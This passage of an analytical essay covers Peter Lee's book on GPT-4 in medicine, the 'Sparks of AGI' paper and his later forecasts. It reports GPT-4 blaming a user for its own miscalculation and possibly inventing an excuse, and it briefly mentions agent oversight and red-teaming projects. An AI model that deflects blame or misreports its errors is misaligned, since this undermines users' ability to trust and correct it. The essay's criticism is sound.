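Lee wanted doctors, rather than technology companies, to decide whether and how medicine should use such systems, and a book seemed the fastest way to prepare them. Microsoft's public relations staff hated the idea, he said at Harvard. He and Kohane also worried that readers would see the book as a sales pitch, and neither trusted his own writing. They therefore brought in Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist who had worked with Kohane before. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them rush, and the book came out in April 2023.

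Lee wrote the opening chapters, on his encounter with the model, its use in the clinic and whether it understands anything. Kohane wrote about its reliability as a medical adviser. He had done a doctorate in AI in the 1980s and had heard big promises before. He was skeptical until he took Davinci3 through the case of a newborn whose sex was unclear, from imaging to a molecular diagnosis. Goldberg represented patients and cut whole pages of unnecessary academic preamble from her coauthors' drafts. Her main feeling about the hallucinations was "Just give it to me" during the months when the other two had access and she did not.

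Lee and his co-authors hoped to persuade readers that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that its risks made very wide testing urgent, and that everyone should have access to it. They expected it to help with almost all of doctors' non-physical work, including notes, letters to insurers, possible diagnoses, research papers, explanations for patients and even advice on bedside manner. Lee thought most about paperwork. He wrote that it took up about half the working day of many doctors and nurses.

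Kohane gave the best argument for moving quickly. Some doctors are brilliant, but others are not, or are too harried to think, and patients of every income see both kinds. When he was training, the doctors in his clinic met at the end of the day to go over about 30 patients, and colleagues' comments would change the treatment of four or five. Nobody has time for that now. A model that helps doctors catch what they overlooked need not be as good as the best doctor to be useful, because the alternative for most patients is one tired doctor with nobody to consult. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but unlike a model, colleagues in a meeting have usually examined patients themselves and can be held to account for bad advice.

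The book gives a frank account of GPT-4's errors. In one case, Kohane asked GPT-4 how closely a patient's blood pressure followed salt intake over ten days, and it gave a correlation of 0.88. When he said that he had calculated 0.97, it suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly. It conceded only after he showed it the output of a statistics program. It then explained that it had forgotten to square a term, though it may have made up that reason. Lee concluded that users should be most alert when the model tells them they are wrong.

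Lee's remedy was to add an AI verifier to the consultation between doctor, patient and AI assistant. The verifier would run in a separate session and check everyone's work, including the doctor's. It has to be separate because the model is poor at acknowledging its mistakes within a conversation. He also insisted that humans always review the output.

On regulation, Lee and his co-authors mostly asked questions rather than proposing rules, including whether GPT-4 should need a license or certificate and whether government agencies should regulate it. Lee wrote that firm answers were impossible. A regulator can use X-rays to test a program that reads them, but nobody can draw up a similar test for a system that will answer any question in medicine. Kohane, at Harvard, added that the authors did not know which medical sources GPT-4 had learned from.

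### Conversations instead of trials

The book's authors selected the conversations it rests on, which is the obvious objection to it. Lee anticipated part of this objection, writing that they had mostly used the model's first response to each prompt to avoid asking repeatedly and keeping the best answer. The authors also stated that they had shortened responses but never altered them. This limits one kind of cherry-picking, but the authors still chose which conversations to print, and readers still can't tell how often the model fails.

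In a Forbes column, Millenson (2023) similarly criticized the journal article for calling GPT-4's responses to doctors generally useful without giving details. He contrasted it with a Stanford test in which researchers gave the model 64 clinical scenarios to assess its safety and usefulness. To him, the findings suggested that doctors should not yet rely on GPT-4 for a curbside consult.

Printing the conversations at length does let readers check them, and several contain mistakes that Lee let pass:

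- He asked GPT-4 to put Meg's newly ordered blood tests into a standard data format. It produced a record marked as final, with a result of 7.2 for a test nobody had run. The number was probably a placeholder, but hospital software might not know that.
- He asked it to explain an insurance statement. It reported that the plan allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, leaving the patient to pay $24.39. The difference is $14.39. Most likely the allowed amount was really $126.62 and one digit was wrong.
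- He asked for statistics on paperwork. GPT-4 attributed a figure about nurses to a 2019 study in the Journal of General Internal Medicine. The footnote that Lee added to support it cites an article in a different journal, Applied Clinical Informatics.

These are small slips, and some may be the publisher's. But they count against the proposal that human review will make the system safe. Lee is an expert, he was writing about hallucination, and he had months to check the text. A doctor finishing notes at eleven at night is much less likely to catch such errors. The journal article raised this problem when it asked how much more fact-checking than proofreading such a tool would require. If it requires a lot more, much of the promised saving in paperwork disappears.

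The prologue, in which a young doctor uses GPT-4 throughout a shift, is even weaker evidence. The authors called it fiction but claimed that everything in it was well within the model's documented abilities. The doctor's phone finds a recent paper and reads the latest laboratory results, but the GPT-4 that Lee quoted a few pages later had no information from after September 2021. The scene would require connecting the model to a search engine and to hospital records, and making such connections has often been the hard part of medical computing. David Shaywitz, who moderated the Harvard event, reminded Lee that in their earlier work on Covid data the obstacle had been getting the information into one place.

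Critics could also point to the companies' involvement. Microsoft and OpenAI gave Lee his access and his assignment, Altman wrote the book's foreword, and Nuance was already building GPT-4 into a note-taking product. Kohane was a guest editor of the journal's AI series while writing the book with Lee, the lead author of one of its articles, though he did not necessarily handle that article. Lee and his co-authors answered that neither Microsoft, OpenAI nor Harvard Medical School had editorial control of the book, and in the journal Lee, Bubeck and Petro admitted their bias as employees. In his foreword, Altman also acknowledged that GPT-4 could be inaccurate and endorsed the call for work on its limits.

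That reply is fair on the question of honesty, since the book prints many embarrassing failures that a company's marketing department would have cut. Independence still matters because hardly anyone else could test the model before its release, and OpenAI had changed it by the time outsiders had access. Lee's team reran its journal examples on the new version, but nobody without early access could check what the authors had seen in Davinci3.

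### The forecasts and the 2025 podcast

The authors were soon proved right that people would not wait for permission to use these tools. By the Harvard event, an immunologist had told Kohane that he was using ChatGPT for second opinions on his patients, and other doctors were posting about using it to write to insurers. Goldberg had heard of a nurse with eight weeks of severe hand pain whom two specialists had failed to help. The nurse typed her clinical data into a chatbot, which listed drugs that could cause such pain. She was taking one of them, and when she stopped, the pain went away. Stories like this show that the tools can help, but stories of patients who followed bad advice are less likely to be told at a book launch.

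Goldberg also cited a new study in JAMA Internal Medicine that compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to medical questions from Reddit. Evaluators were about ten times more likely to consider the chatbot's answers empathetic. Goldberg noted that a chatbot can write five paragraphs in ten seconds. The doctors were replying to strangers on the internet, so the result may be weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

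Lee made a bolder forecast about paperwork in March 2023, when he said that large language models were "on the verge of solving some long-standing problems in medical documentation". Shaywitz objected that doctors' software would soon be writing requests that insurers' software would refuse. Lee replied that Bill Gates had made much the same point to him about email, where one person's AI turns three bullet points into a flowery message and the recipient's AI reduces it to three again. Lee accepted the point and hoped that better-connected systems would make such requests unnecessary, but said this was now a social and business problem. If so, software that writes requests faster may increase their number.

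Two years later he returned to the forecasts in a Microsoft Research podcast, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, which ran from March to August 2025. He explained that he and his co-authors had written in secret and had to guess, and he asked what they had got right, what they had missed, and what had come faster or proved harder than they expected. His clearest admission was that the technology was hard to put to use. He described a stage of chagrin that followed amazement and sleepless work, because "actually understanding how to harness it in real life is not easy". The book had treated putting the technology to use mostly as a matter of checking its output. By the last episode, the three authors were discussing whether care teams and medical specialties would have to change.

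Lee chose guests who knew hospitals well, including the head of the Mayo Clinic and the executives responsible for AI or innovation at two University of California health systems. He also invited a patient advocate and specialists in ethics and bias. Other guests had a stake in the tools' success, including a Microsoft scientist, a vice president of the medical records company Epic, and Bubeck, who had by then left Microsoft for OpenAI. The guests could describe where hospitals were using the tools and what got in the way, but interviews cannot establish whether the tools save doctors time or prevent mistakes. That requires trials comparing doctors who have the tools with doctors who don't.

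## What Lee has said about AGI, benefits and risks

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Lee gave his fullest account of where AI was heading. He was one of very few people outside OpenAI who had already used the model for half a year. GPT-4 made one of his views, which dated from ten years earlier, somewhat harder to defend.

### The warning about secrecy

In November 2013, four months into his first stint as head of Microsoft Research, Lee told Xconomy that secrecy "seems to have become cool" in the computer industry and that this was dangerous. He said it had even spread to universities, where he knew of eight or nine groups working on deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind today's AI, that were keeping quiet about their plans. He promised to make Microsoft Research even more open.

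The speech recognition project Lee liked to cite was a good argument for openness. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer at the University of Toronto, began working on it with Microsoft's researchers in 2009. They cut the error rate from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight, and Google and the speech company Nuance changed their own products in response.

Lee never proposed to publish everything. With Kinect, Microsoft's system for controlling a computer by gesture and voice, his researchers published the foundational work and kept quiet about future products. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with GPT-4, letting the public use the product while disclosing little about how it was made. In *First Contact*, a chapter of his 2023 book, Lee called the model's development "secretive". He had no right to disclose the details of OpenAI's model, but he had agreed to secrecy on OpenAI's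 terms. His own researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, which made their best-known paper much harder to defend.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues, including Lee, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in March 2023. The paper reported 155 pages of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but according to The Decoder, the paper used the term for a system at the human level and presented GPT-4 as only a first step toward more general systems. This was a smaller claim than the title suggested, though Axios, in *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), still took the paper to mean that GPT-4 had climbed "several rungs higher than anyone thought".

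Bubeck explained on a Microsoft Research podcast why he distrusted the usual tests. AI researchers normally use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that should not be in the system's training data. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody at Microsoft could be sure what it included. Google had hidden a code in its Big Bench collection to reveal whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Tests designed for people mislead in a different way. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website on a mock interview for programmers at Amazon, but the interview was designed for candidates who can remember one day's work the next, which GPT-4 could not do.

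Bubeck instead asked the model for things that nobody was likely to have put online, then questioned it about its answers. He thought that explaining and discussing an answer were essential to intelligence, which he admitted is hard to define.

Bubeck's favorite test began one night when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, his three-year-old daughter's favorite animal, in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to make diagrams with code. The model had to turn a body, legs and a horn into shapes and positions, and it produced an abstract but recognizable unicorn. Bubeck argued that it could not have copied one, because people were unlikely to have drawn unicorns in a mathematical language. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the animal a unicorn again. It did, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of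 a New York Times article from May 2023.

GPT-4's repair of the damaged program is better evidence than its drawing. Bubeck could only guess what was in the training data, but the researchers had made the damaged program themselves, and GPT-4 had to work out what was missing and where it belonged. The test shows that GPT-4 could connect the names of body parts with places in a picture, which was remarkable for a system trained to predict words. Bubeck's conclusion that the model "really understands what is a unicorn" goes too far.

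In another test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It put the eggs on the book in three rows and laid the laptop flat on top. It then stood the nail on the bottle cap, point upward, and wrote that the nail's "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. The flat head keeps the nail in place, so GPT-4 found a workable arrangement but gave a false reason for it.

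Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote one word after another and was bad at planning ahead. He gave the example of asking it to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, to get a particular new result. To reach 595, for instance, a person would try the digits in turn and find that changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7. GPT-4 guessed instead. A wrong guess then became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to justify the mistake. It also invented facts, including the location of a McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

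Bubeck thought GPT-4 lacked a memory of past conversations and the ability to learn new concepts easily, both of which full AGI would need. It also had not discovered anything new. He said that proving a theorem beyond human mathematicians would settle the matter, and he imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Lee's former university, criticized the paper, telling the Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that its introduction called its approach subjective and informal and conceded that it might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, dismissed the paper as hype.

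A more serious problem was that outsiders could not repeat the tests. The team had used GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If the public version drew a worse unicorn, that would not show whether the paper's result was wrong. Bubeck was right that the old benchmarks were no longer a good test of GPT-4, but they should be replaced with new questions and scoring rules fixed in advance, rather than conversations that the experimenters select and interpret themselves.

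Lee and Bubeck told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe the model's behavior and settled on the title "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. It did, but the explanation did not help their case, because they had chosen the title for its appeal, as one would choose a product name.

### Lee's own words on AGI

Bubeck credited Lee with one of the early experiments, an analysis of the work of the rapper Black Thought. In public, Lee described GPT-4 more cautiously than Bubeck did, but he made rather bold predictions about what would follow it.

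On a Microsoft Research podcast (2023), Lee described the first time he saw the model demonstrated. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave it multiple-choice questions from the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit, and then asked it to explain its answers. Lee noticed that it kept using the word "because". In 2013 he had told Xconomy that machine learning typically finds correlations and not causes, but this model seemed to reason from cause to effect. He told Eric Horvitz, who was sitting beside him, that it should be impossible, and Horvitz replied, "I have no idea."

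Lee's surprise was reasonable, but the word "because" is weak evidence, as the nail on the bottle shows. A model trained on millions of explanations can produce one whether or not the reason it gives is sound. Lee said on the podcast that users who know a model isn't sentient still can't help feeling that it is, just as people can't stop seeing an optical illusion by willpower. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, made a similar point to the Times about the debate over the paper, saying that everybody anthropomorphizes complicated machines, including the people who work on them.

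Lee told his audience at the University of Washington that month, "We don't understand how or why these capabilities have come out." GeekWire reported his example of Sudoku, which GPT-4 did badly because a solver has to go back and reconsider, while the model only moves forward. "It's a different kind of intelligence," he said. He did see "signs of an understanding of how the world works", for instance in its ability to imagine being in an exam room. Lee thus considered the model intelligent in an unfamiliar way that nobody could yet explain, which is easier to defend than Bubeck's hypothesis that GPT-4 had to become intelligent to make sense of so much varied data.

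His forecast was much less cautious. He said on the podcast that very general AI, at or possibly beyond the human level, looked increasingly inevitable and was "maybe much less than five years" away. Lee likes to plan research by asking what will definitely be true at some future date and working backward. His earlier example was that cancer would be largely solved in ten years, so when he calls something inevitable he may mean only that it is likely. He was also extrapolating from a single large jump, and he knew one model very well but not how OpenAI had built it.

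Lee's forecast has held up better than one might have expected. "GPT-4 is not the disruption," he said in the same lecture. "It's going to be the models that are coming next." Later systems have proved theorems that human mathematicians had not, the kind of demonstration Bubeck had asked for. Excelling at mathematics is not the same as having general ability, and people who want AGI to have a body and experience of the physical world will not accept these results as proof of it. But more than a year of Lee's five-year timetable remains, and it no longer looks reckless.

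He also predicted that success would be hard on the researchers. One of Microsoft Research's first three groups in 1991 worked on three-dimensional graphics. The technology then went into every phone, and by 2023, Lee said, the organization no longer did that research. The same had happened to compilers, his own field, and he expected research on language models to start fading over the next decade. The transfer of the AI Frontiers laboratory to Microsoft's product side in 2026 fits this prediction. The graphics example holds up less well, because Microsoft Research returned to the field in 2025 with RenderFormer, which produces 3D images using machine learning instead of the traditional physics-based techniques.

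### Risks and regulation

Lee listed the risks that worried him on the same March 2023 podcast. Users might goad a model into saying something harmful, as he had known since Tay, or into spreading misinformation. He also saw "bigger looming issues": regulation, the loss of jobs, "perhaps at societal scale", and new divides between people with and without access to AI. He thought "responsible AI", the field's usual term for such concerns, no longer fitted and suggested "societal AI". Microsoft Research had published a position paper under that name by the end of 2025. Lee gave no estimate of job losses and proposed no remedy, which is a thin response from someone who expected human-level AI within a few years.

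Lee said much more about regulation, mostly in connection with medicine. As in his book, he argued that the tests regulators use for narrow medical programs, such as one Microsoft had helped develop to read patterns in immune cells, do not work for GPT-4. He called the model "a doctor's brain in a box", a phrase he admitted was overdramatic. He concluded that for now the rules should apply to the people who use the model, and that doctors and hospitals should write and enforce them, through medical licensing if necessary. Meanwhile, he said, universities should study how to test such a system so that regulators might one day certify it. He warned that it would be a mistake for regulators "or anyone to overreact at this point".

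This makes sense, because a certificate based on a meaningless test would be worse than none. But a regulator who was just as ignorant could decide to keep the model out of dangerous uses until somebody worked out how to test it. A careful doctor can check what GPT-4 writes, but rules for users leave out OpenAI, which has the most control because only it can change the model. Lee also had a business interest in the matter. He observed that back-office work in healthcare was "bread and butter for Microsoft's businesses". And if he believed his own forecast, regulators did not have long for the study and debate he recommended. Speaking to a hall of healthcare professionals later that year, he stressed the serious risks to patients, as Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023) reported.

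Lee did not include the loss of human control over AI among the risks he listed in March 2023. Bubeck touched on it in his own interview. He thought future systems would have to run experiments to discover new facts, and he asked whether people really wanted to let them run code and use the internet. Two other colleagues, Kevin Scott and Horvitz, soon went further by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Although their signatures are not evidence of Lee's own view, they show that a senior person at Microsoft could raise the subject publicly without embarrassment.

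### Science and knowledge work, 2024 to 2026

Lee, by then president of Microsoft Research, named three main technical hurdles ahead in AI when GeekWire asked him in autumn 2024.

The first was to teach AI the "languages" of nature. Transformers had turned out to be equally good at learning the structure of proteins, battery materials and air currents in the upper atmosphere. Lee wanted to know whether a model that combined these with human language would gain "new superpowers". An experiment Bubeck had described gave him some reason to hope so. One network learned to solve sets of equations with three unknowns but no more, while a second, which also learned from Wikipedia, could handle four or five as well. Lee had called a similar finding "mysterious and weird" in 2023, and had wondered whether there are forms of mathematics that people can't see because their brains are wired for language.

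The second was agents, which would need more autonomy and the ability to react to the results of their own actions and to work in teams with people and one another. Agents have improved very quickly. In 2024 they could browse the web and book trips, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lee did not name control of such agents as a separate hurdle, which seems a real omission, since he put autonomy first. His organization did work on control, and its 2025 projects included Magentic-UI, a prototype for studying how people can oversee an agent, and RedCodeAgent, which attacks programming agents to find their weaknesses.

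The third was the data centers, where even replacing old machines or routing cables had become a difficult research problem. Microsoft's capital spending had just reached $19 billion in a single quarter. In a remark printed in Microsoft Research's review of 2025, Lee said that the true value of AI "hasn't been invented", yet "we are in a race" to build the infrastructure to deliver it to the world. This is a candid description of the industry but a weak justification for the spending, because a company that doesn't know what the valuable use will be can't know how much computing it will need, or where.

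When he moved to Microsoft Science in March 2026, Lee claimed that AI would reshape all advanced knowledge work, and scientific research above all. The best support for this comes from mathematics, where proofs can be checked without experiments, and often by computer, so AI can go from an idea to an established result very quickly. In the natural sciences, his own laboratories had produced useful models of proteins and weather, but these are tools for scientists, and each mostly learned only one of nature's languages. They do not yet show the superpowers he hoped would come from combining those languages.

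Medicine, where he meant to spend his time, is slower still. According to Herrera, Microsoft said in 2025 that its tool diagnosed disease four times as accurately as a group of doctors, at a fraction of the cost. Even if hospitals got the same results, new treatments would still need trials in patients, and faster computers do little to shorten those.

By October 2026 Lee was speaking more modestly. He told Herrera that medicine and Formula 1 both depend on highly trained people who must make quick, consequential decisions together without enough information. He said the important thing in both fields was to add AI in a way that helps these people without distracting them. His new duties will include advising Mercedes on how the sport's regulators might govern the use of AI.
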